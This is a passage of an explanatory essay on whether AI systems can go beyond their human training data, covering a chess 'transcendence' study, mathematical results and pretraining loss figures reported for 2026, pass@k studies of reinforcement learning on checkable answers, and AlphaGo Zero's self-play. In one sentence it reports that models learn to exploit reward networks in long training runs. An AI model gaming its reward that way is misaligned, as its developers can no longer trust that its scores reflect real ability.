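The experts don't have to be right most of the time. Suppose one pupil always gets multiplication right and guesses among ten options in division, while another does the reverse. Each scores 55% on a test with equal numbers of both. Averaging their answers to any question gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and each wrong answer 0.05. A model that learns this average and samples at low temperature picks the right answer every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that this works for experts who have separate strengths and answer at random elsewhere, provided the test covers more than one expert's field.

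They then tried it in chess, training models of 50 million weights to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion games for the period they used. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap. The training text contained moves and results, but no ratings, rules or picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to make a legal move in five tries.

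At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage is expected to score about 95% of the points, so the first model was far better than any player it learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, probably those where a blunder decides the game. If different players blunder in different positions, sampling at a low temperature corrects their mistakes by acting as a vote among them.

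However, the model capped at 1500 did not beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, which fits their theory that a vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If most pupils forget to carry the same digit, low temperature makes the model give their wrong answer more reliably. Silver and Sutton's imaginary system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago would have the same problem, since a majority vote among people who explain thunder through spirits would produce the same explanation.

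Voting is only one way a model can surpass the experts it learns from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it skill denoising and separate it from skill selection and skill generalization. Roughly, skill selection means drawing on the right expert for each question, and skill generalization means combining what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could. They studied these in an artificial setting where simulated experts wrote text about facts in a network, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped the model surpass the experts.

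Another objection to the ceiling is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* (2023). Someone writing a worksheet can use a calculator, and scientists run an experiment before writing up its results. To predict these texts correctly, a model would have to work out the answers without the calculator or the experiment. Its training objective therefore doesn't limit it to human ability. Training may not get it that far, though, because a model can lower its average error in many easier ways than by learning to foresee experimental results.

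So imitation can surpass its sources, as a small chess model shows. But the experiment doesn't rule out a more modest worry, that imitation may not go beyond what people can already do. Both successful models ended up at about the level of ordinary players whom the researchers had left out of the data. Unlike AlphaZero, neither found a kind of chess unknown to people.

### Mathematical results beyond human knowledge

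By the end of 2026, AI systems built on human text had gone well beyond what people knew. Mowshowitz's *AI #169* calls OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem the first truly impressive mathematical result from an AI. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

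In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach until, by his account, Claude overtook him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

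A majority vote among mathematicians could not have produced that proof, because none of them had it. The proof therefore shows that an AI that starts from human text can go beyond its sources. But the systems involved drew on much more than human text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of a model that had already helped to solve long-open problems, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, but doesn't specify how much each contributed.

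Feedback from a proof checker may also contribute to a system's success in mathematics. A system that tries again after Lean rejects part of its proof is learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, even if its weights stay the same. Its success may therefore come partly from human text, partly from earlier RL and partly from trial and error on the problem itself.

To separate these causes, a laboratory could take its strongest base model, teach it to write proofs by imitation alone, and give it the same problems, the same number of attempts and the same checker. It could also apply its newest RL methods to an old base model. If the first system solved most of the problems and the second almost none, pretraining would be the main cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have the models to make this comparison but have not published one for these results.

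In an essay for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki recalls that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began to arrive once it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. This suggests that pretraining was responsible, since earlier models also had RL and had not produced results on that scale. The evidence would be stronger if only the pretraining had changed.

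### Whether pretraining is slowing down

Reports of a slowdown began in late 2024. Understanding AI described a year in which the leading companies released small models that did surprisingly well, but no large ones that did dramatically better. It cited press reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all been disappointed by recent large training runs. OpenAI's model, code-named Orion, beat its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. SemiAnalysis disagreed about Anthropic's run, saying that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well but cost too much to sell.

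GPT-4.5 also disappointed many people when it appeared in February 2025. But pretraining can stall because companies stop scaling it up, even if models could still learn more from human text. Transformer gives two reasons for companies to stop. First, chips were scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 of them. Second, reasoning models offered comparable gains, for a time, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead but was on hold until the cheap gains from reasoning ran out.

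Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge from finished models whether learning from human text was reaching a limit. Then Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity series as part of a proposal that companies agree on shared limits to the pace of development. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table combines Pachocki's approximate figures with one from Microsoft and those in Jared Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, as reported by IT之家. The last column converts each figure to the geometric average of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next tokens, assuming natural logarithms.

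| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model at which the new mathematics began | about 0.76 | 47% |

Small differences in the table matter more than they seem to, because they compound over many tokens. The model at 0.76 has an error 0.15 per token lower than GPT-4's. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that makes the correct text e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times more probable.

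The figure fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then stayed almost flat for a long stretch, falling by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. The figure then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and fell further for an unreleased model. Microsoft's figure helps to locate the middle of this fall, because the company used OpenAI's test text and tokenizer and put its model in the same range as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol.

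Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data was slowing. OpenAI's figures at the time would have supported them, but as a claim about a permanent limit, it has not held up. Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, with AI helping to design the most recent models. If he is right, the earlier flat years were due more to the limits of OpenAI's research and compute than to how little was left to learn from human text. However, his account does not cover what the newer models trained on. They may well have used text that earlier models had generated and checked, in which case some of the improvement in pretraining would have come from experience.

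Some of the curve's shape could come from the way OpenAI measured it. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord has raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts it but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. A known difficulty is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict.

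Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer, and GPT-4's total error on it is 910, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer cuts the file into 920 tokens, an equally good model still has a total error of 910, but that is 0.99 per token. The model would look no better than GPT-3.5. An uncorrected change of this kind would therefore make the flat stretch after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that future comparisons divide the total error by the number of bytes in the file, which removes the problem.

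Anthropic's figures make it less likely that the drop is purely a measurement artifact. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss also shows a large drop, for an internal model from November 2026. Two companies using different test texts are unlikely to have made the same measurement error in the same year.

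Another uncertainty is how much error even an ideal predictor would make, since some text is arbitrary, such as a programmer's choice of a variable name. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows this floor. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3. The floor therefore affects how much models can still learn from human text, and it can't be determined from the curve until progress begins to level off for good.

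### How prediction relates to ability

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He bases this on earlier progress in the series, where fluent conversation came with GPT-3.5, useful step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4, and new mathematics at about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematics but objects that it doesn't establish a cause, because nearly everything about AI models improves over time, including RL, tools and the compute available for each answer, so each will correlate with the rest.

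Kaplan's figures for Claude give this objection some support, as his figures for OpenAI's models did. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its revision (known as 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Pachocki lists this mismatch among the weaknesses of his own measure, since step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity.

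AI progress as a whole did not slow down during the years when pretraining was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. Progress on a separate measure from the research organization METR, based on how long a task AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more focus on RL. This is again a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that text prediction drives all progress, since OpenAI's text prediction barely improved over that period.

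The two kinds of evidence cover different periods, so both can be right. Post-training may have driven the gains of the flat years, and pretraining may have driven many of the gains in 2026. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed to the later gains. There is a separate dispute about whether RL creates abilities or brings out ones the model already learned in pretraining.

### Where text alone is not enough

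Since pretraining is still improving, the need for a new source of data is less urgent than Silver and Sutton suggested. Ord calculated that text also supplies far more information per token than a pass/fail reward. But a fixed body of text, however efficient to learn from, doesn't supply harder problems once a model has mastered the ones it contains. A system that learns by acting can move on to harder problems as it improves, and its failures show which problems are worth practicing.

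The supply of text to learn from can still grow. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts can go into the next model's pretraining data, along with everything people write about them. But someone or something must catch the errors first if the next model is to learn something true from them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in October 2026. New text of this kind extends human knowledge only because a person or a program has tested it, so the growth of the supply also depends on experience.

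How much a system needs experience also depends on the subject. Mathematical theorems follow from axioms, so a system could in principle prove them with only a textbook and enough thought. The effect of a new drug on the liver doesn't follow from the medical literature. A model may make a good guess from similar molecules, but if nobody has given the drug to a patient, the answer is not in the text. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how far human text can take AI in medicine.

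## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers: new ability or old ability brought out

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks reinforcement learning (RL) draws out what a model already learned in pretraining. If he is right, experience mainly helps developers get more out of human text. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this view on mathematics, programming and artificial puzzles, where a program can check the model's answer.

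### How the algorithm works

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the group's average and then rescales the result. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24 and two of them end in 408. A program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. GRPO then gives each attempt an advantage:

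Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Each of the two right attempts gets a score of +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones gets −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's score, so the total upward and downward pushes are equal.

If a fraction p of the attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among eight attempts therefore gets +2.65, while each of seven successes gets +0.38, so the model learns most from rare successes. It learns nothing if all eight attempts fail or all succeed.

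Writing the attempts takes a lot of computing time, so developers make several small updates from each batch. The model changes with each update, so GRPO tracks how much more or less likely each attempt has become and stops adjusting for that attempt once the change passes a set limit. Many developers also add a penalty for departing too far from the base model. An older algorithm, PPO, compares each attempt's score with the prediction of a second neural network. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which takes less computing.

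### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The first prominent open demonstration of this training came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying GRPO directly to the company's base model, DeepSeek-V3, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The researchers skipped that step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

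DeepSeek prompted the model to reason first and then answer, and used fixed rules to calculate the reward. The rules gave equal weight to correctness, which in programming meant passing a set of tests, and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a reward network for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks in long training runs.

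Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. The run lasted 10,400 updates, which gives the 5.3 million episodes that Thinking Machines counted. DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, where its accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote among several answers reached 86.7%. Both results are well above the average human competitor's. Some accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% for single attempts, the figure DeepSeek first reported.

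The model's answers also grew much longer during training. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often. DeepSeek had not shown it how to do any of this. But the model also began to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. Some of the improvement depended on allowing longer answers. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

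The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is in accuracy on single attempts, which doesn't show whether RL gave the model a new ability or made it use an old one more consistently. The base model might have solved about one problem in six every time and the others never, in which case RL taught it to solve new problems. Or it might have solved every problem in about one attempt out of six. Sixteen attempts at a problem would then include at least one right answer 93% of the time, and RL only had to make the model more consistent.

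### What happens with many attempts

Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, can help to distinguish them. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

On any single problem, the model with the higher p is ahead at every k, but over a set of problems, which model is ahead can depend on k. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. After RL, it has a 50% chance of solving seven of them but never solves the other three.

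| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 35% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% |
| 64 | 73% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model eventually solves more of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared four base models with their RL-trained versions on six test sets, ranging from school problems to the AIME. The base models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama families and had 7 to 32 billion weights. The researchers also ran tests on programming and on mathematical questions about images. The RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test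 set with many physics problems, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128.

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models could not. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of these.

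Yue and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of possible texts. A model finds rewards only near what it already tends to write, because attempts far from that usually turn into nonsense. They found that training a 7-billion-weight model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve, putting it ahead of its base model at every k. This doesn't settle where the ability came from, because R1 had itself learned partly through RL.

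The evidence that RL *narrows* the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it adds little to that range. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 competition problems for 450 updates. Its single-attempt accuracy on separate test problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. But at 128 problems per update, the model went through its training problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its own 1.6 times. The model ended up scoring 42.5% on the problems it had practiced, far above its score on new ones, so some of the narrowing may come from memorization. In a comparison of six RL algorithms on the same test problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. On an easier test set, all six scored slightly higher than the base model.

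### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can overstate what a base model can do, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared a Qwen2.5 base model of 32 billion weights with an RL-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was greater on the 2025 problems, which the base model can't have memorized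 because they were published after its training data ended. On two easier test sets the difference was small, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

The result depends on who judges the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an AI model with 8 billion weights as the judge. They inspected some of its decisions themselves, but it may still give higher ratings to the orderly style that RL tends to produce. Yue and colleagues had read a small number of solutions by hand. On AIME problems that their base model rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases.

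Even people can miss errors in a solution when its final answer is correct. Yue and colleagues present a base model's solution to one problem as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model twice notices a contradiction and starts again, which supports their view that base models can already correct themselves. It then sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so the final answer of 73 is correct.

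A program is much less likely to pass a set of tests by luck, so programming gives cleaner evidence. Wen and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight model before and after RL on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On most versions, the trained model kept its lead even at large k. This conflicts with the earlier programming results, although both groups included a starting model that had learned from R1's solutions. Their different training recipes may explain the disagreement.

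Wen and colleagues also proved that rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the others reach it 5% of the time. The overall success rate is 22%, so the average advantage is +1.64 for sound reasoning and −0.41 for unsound reasoning. GRPO therefore reinforces sound reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. But this effect disappears once every attempt gets the answer right. In their training run, typically about 30% of the right answers came with flawed reasoning on questions the model had fully mastered.

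### Combining old skills

Mathematics and programming problems have a further drawback as tests: nobody outside the developer knows how many similar ones the base model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this by inventing a task. They wrote 25 functions that transform text and gave them meaningless names. One removes repeated letters, turning "aab" into "ab", and another puts marks around each letter. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to predict the output of each function. They then used RL to train it on pairs of functions, with the output of the first going into the second. They tested the model by chaining functions that had not appeared in the RL stage.

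Practice on pairs also raised accuracy on longer chains, from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Practice on single functions left accuracy near zero on both. The researchers also trained a model to imitate its own correct solutions to the pairs, a method called rejection fine-tuning, but its accuracy on chains of three never rose above 2.6%.

On single functions and pairs, the RL-trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, just as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder chains the lead grew with more attempts. With five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. A test set that mixes easy and hard problems can therefore hide a new skill.

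The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics scored about 17% on puzzles with three numbers. After RL on chains of text functions alone, it scored 35%. A model that had practiced the chains but never learned the basics failed completely.

Other studies have found that practicing skills separately is not enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on individual mathematical skills rarely helped with problems that needed two of them together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on operations such as adding an item to a list or a search tree. Practicing individual operations hardly improved performance on sequences, while practicing sequences improved both. On the most complex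 task, models got nearly all individual operations right but failed almost all the long sequences. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that their model learned to chain functions only when it practiced chains.

*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their work. In its experiments, RL on chains of three to five mathematical steps succeeded if the model had already seen some two-step chains during imitation training. Without those examples, RL did not improve the model, even though it had all the separate skills.

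In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) followed a new skill as it formed. They pretrained a model from scratch on an artificial puzzle with known rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, it could reliably solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

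It did this by merging steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Its pretraining data contained no such shortcuts. At first, RL mainly made the single steps more reliable, and shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 updates. Rejection fine-tuning also led the model to try many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. That method trains the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid steps that didn't prevent success. GRPO also uses failed attempts at the same problem, so invalid shortcuts that appear mostly in failures become rarer. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar gain for a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that simplified logic circuits.

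RL can only reinforce what a model already writes at least sometimes, but it can still make the model able to complete tasks that it couldn't complete in practice before. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts, which is more than anyone could realistically run. If practice on shorter tasks raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the whole task about 35% of the time, even though RL has only made steps it could already do more likely.

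### What the model needs before RL

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether RL creates new ability or brings out old ability depends on what the model can already do. Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each component skill when told which one to use.

A model that has the skills and sometimes produces complete solutions needs only *amplification*. RL makes its successes more frequent, so its score rises a lot when it gets one attempt per problem and only a little when it gets many. The results of Yue and colleagues fit this case. A model that has the skills but almost never combines them must learn *composition*, as with the longer chains of text functions. When a component skill is *missing*, as in the model that never learned the basics of Countdown, developers usually have to teach that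 skill some other way before RL can help.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit numbers. The first moves the leading digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The second adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each problem required two to four operations and used both kinds. Three small models received different imitation training and then the same RL. The table gives their accuracy on single attempts before and after RL.

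| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both operations, then 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

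Two of the models could perform both operations almost perfectly but learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. Gemma did learn, although it had solved none of the test problems before RL. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were evidently enough for it to start learning.

The second row of results does not fit Qu's scheme well. After 300 mixed examples, the models could use the second operation inside a chain but still failed to perform it alone, so the test of separate skills missed a skill that the models had. Qu acknowledges that this measure may not improve on predictions made from the rate of complete solutions alone.

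The experiments support a simpler rule, that RL can improve a model only if some of its attempts succeed. This may also explain the conflicting results on chains. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs when RL began. In *Select and Improve*, RL began with chains of three or more steps, and a model that had never seen a chain may have had no successes to learn from.

Pretraining can provide those first successes earlier than developers usually assume. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to versions saved during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this early stage failed. RL was less effective on competition problems. Adding 10 billion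 tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from RL much more than making the model four times larger did. A model's ability to learn from experience therefore depends heavily on the text used to pretrain it.

Bansal and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the narrowing. When they applied RL directly to a base model, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. When they first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the imitation stage causes the narrowing. It can't be the only cause, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in mathematics, and the base models still overtook the RL-trained ones. That often took more than 32 attempts, the most that Bansal and colleagues tested.

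### Whether this applies to the largest models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. According to Wen and colleagues, most research on this kind of RL uses models with at most 32 billion because of the cost. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero, has 671 billion.

Scale could change the results in two ways. A larger model has learned more in pretraining, so on more tasks RL only has to amplify what the model can already do. But a longer RL run gives rare successes more chances to occur. If a model solves a kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, a run as long as R1-Zero's would produce about 530 successes if it consisted only of such problems. The training run in which pass@256 fell to 63.9% had fewer than half a million attempts, about a twelfth as many as R1-Zero's. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL would eventually take a model beyond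 what its base model can do.

Leading laboratories can also choose their training tasks. A model gains little from practice on problems it already solves, so laboratories have a strong reason to look for ones it solves only occasionally. As the model improves, they can move on to longer tasks, much as practice on pairs of text functions prepared a model for chains of four. This should favor composition more than a single pass through a fixed set of mathematics problems does. A direct test would be to compare a leading model's pass@k curves before and after RL on problems newer than its pretraining data.

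OpenAI's o-series gives only indirect evidence. IT之家 reported figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in which o3 scores well above GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, although the two have almost the same pretraining loss. These figures don't show whether the gain comes from amplification, composition or both, because the index measures finished models and not what GPT-4o's base model could do in a thousand attempts.

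The dispute hardly matters for the claim that most training compute will go to experience. Companies have good reason to pay for amplification, since customers want a model that is right the first time. A right answer that comes once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognize it. Amplification also has plenty of room to improve. Yue and colleagues found that with all six RL algorithms, single-attempt accuracy was still more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

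The claim that most new capability comes from experience depends on what counts as capability. If capability means what a model can do in one attempt, amplification counts, and RL has clearly been a major source. If it means what a model could do in any realistic number of attempts, much of the gain on familiar mathematics problems was already present before RL. Even by this stricter standard, the experiments with text functions and letter puzzles show that RL can create new abilities. Pachocki's description of RL as bringing out latent capabilities is therefore too narrow as a general rule, but it may describe most of what RL has done for a particular model.

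These experiments don't support the claim that human data is unnecessary. Whenever RL succeeded, the model had first learned something useful from pretraining or imitation, and without enough preparation RL often failed completely. The immediate cause of failure was that no attempt earned a reward, but some tasks don't have this problem. In Go, for example, even when two programs choose random legal moves, one of them wins and earns a reward.

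## Self-play and the case for using no human data

Because every game of Go has a winner, DeepMind could train a program called AlphaGo Zero in 2017 without using any human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, who led the work, now hopes to build general intelligence in the same way. His chances depend largely on how much of AlphaGo Zero's success was due to the nature of Go.

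### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points and a pass). The other, v, estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start at random, so at first both outputs are noise.

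Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. At every step along the way, the program picks the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, P(a) is the probability the network assigns to it, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and c is a constant. The second part favors moves that have a high probability and that few simulations have tried. It shrinks as more simulations try a move, so the search results gradually outweigh the network's initial probability.

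Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search finds a strong reply to the first move and sends 200 simulations through that move, 1,300 through the second and 100 through the third. The program converts these counts into search probabilities of about 12%, 81% and 6%, and uses them to choose its move.

When the game ends, the rules give a result z of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network, on positions sampled from recent games, to reduce

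(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

where πₐ is the search probability of a move and pₐ is the network's own probability for it. The full formula adds a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's forecast toward the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities toward those of the search, so in the example the second move rises from 30% toward 81%. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better targets for the next round.

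Reinforcement learning for language models usually gives each attempt a single score. AlphaGo Zero gets a detailed target for every position, as in the token-by-token grading of language models, but it needs no stronger teacher because the same network produces the targets by searching ahead. Toby Ord's limit of one bit per episode still applies to the result of each game, but the search gets much more information from the rules by working out which moves fail.

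The main run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. At 0.4 seconds per move and roughly 200 moves per game, those games would have taken more than 12 years to play one at a time. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours, it won 100 games out of 100 against that version under the conditions of Lee's match, using 4 of Google's AI chips against the older program's 48.

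Silver and colleagues also trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human players. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a collection of professional games. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0%, and a larger one that trained for 40 days predicted 51.3%. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the imitation-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. The imitation-trained player had learned from amateur games, so better examples might have narrowed the gap, but the result shows that a network can predict experts' moves less well and still play better. It also shows that a network with no human examples can predict professionals' moves about half the time, evidently because some of what looks human in Go comes from the game itself.

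### What the game provides

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into AlphaGo Zero: the complete rules, a scoring method, a network structure suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. The list is short, but the rules alone are very useful because they let the program work out exactly what follows from any sequence of moves, with very little computation. On the same assumption of 200 moves per game, the three-day run included about 1.6 trillion simulations, and every one updated the board correctly. The rules also determine whether each game is a win or a loss, so the program cannot earn a reward by impressing a judge.

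How much a learner gets from a game depends on the opponent as much as on the rules. A win or loss is most informative when the learner wins half the time. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns almost nothing from the results. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, so its opponent is about as strong as it is at every stage, from random play to superhuman play, and nobody has to design a sequence of harder opponents.

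The method also worked for chess and the Japanese game shogi, which offer the same advantages. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the algorithm that learned Go, chess and shogi from their rules.

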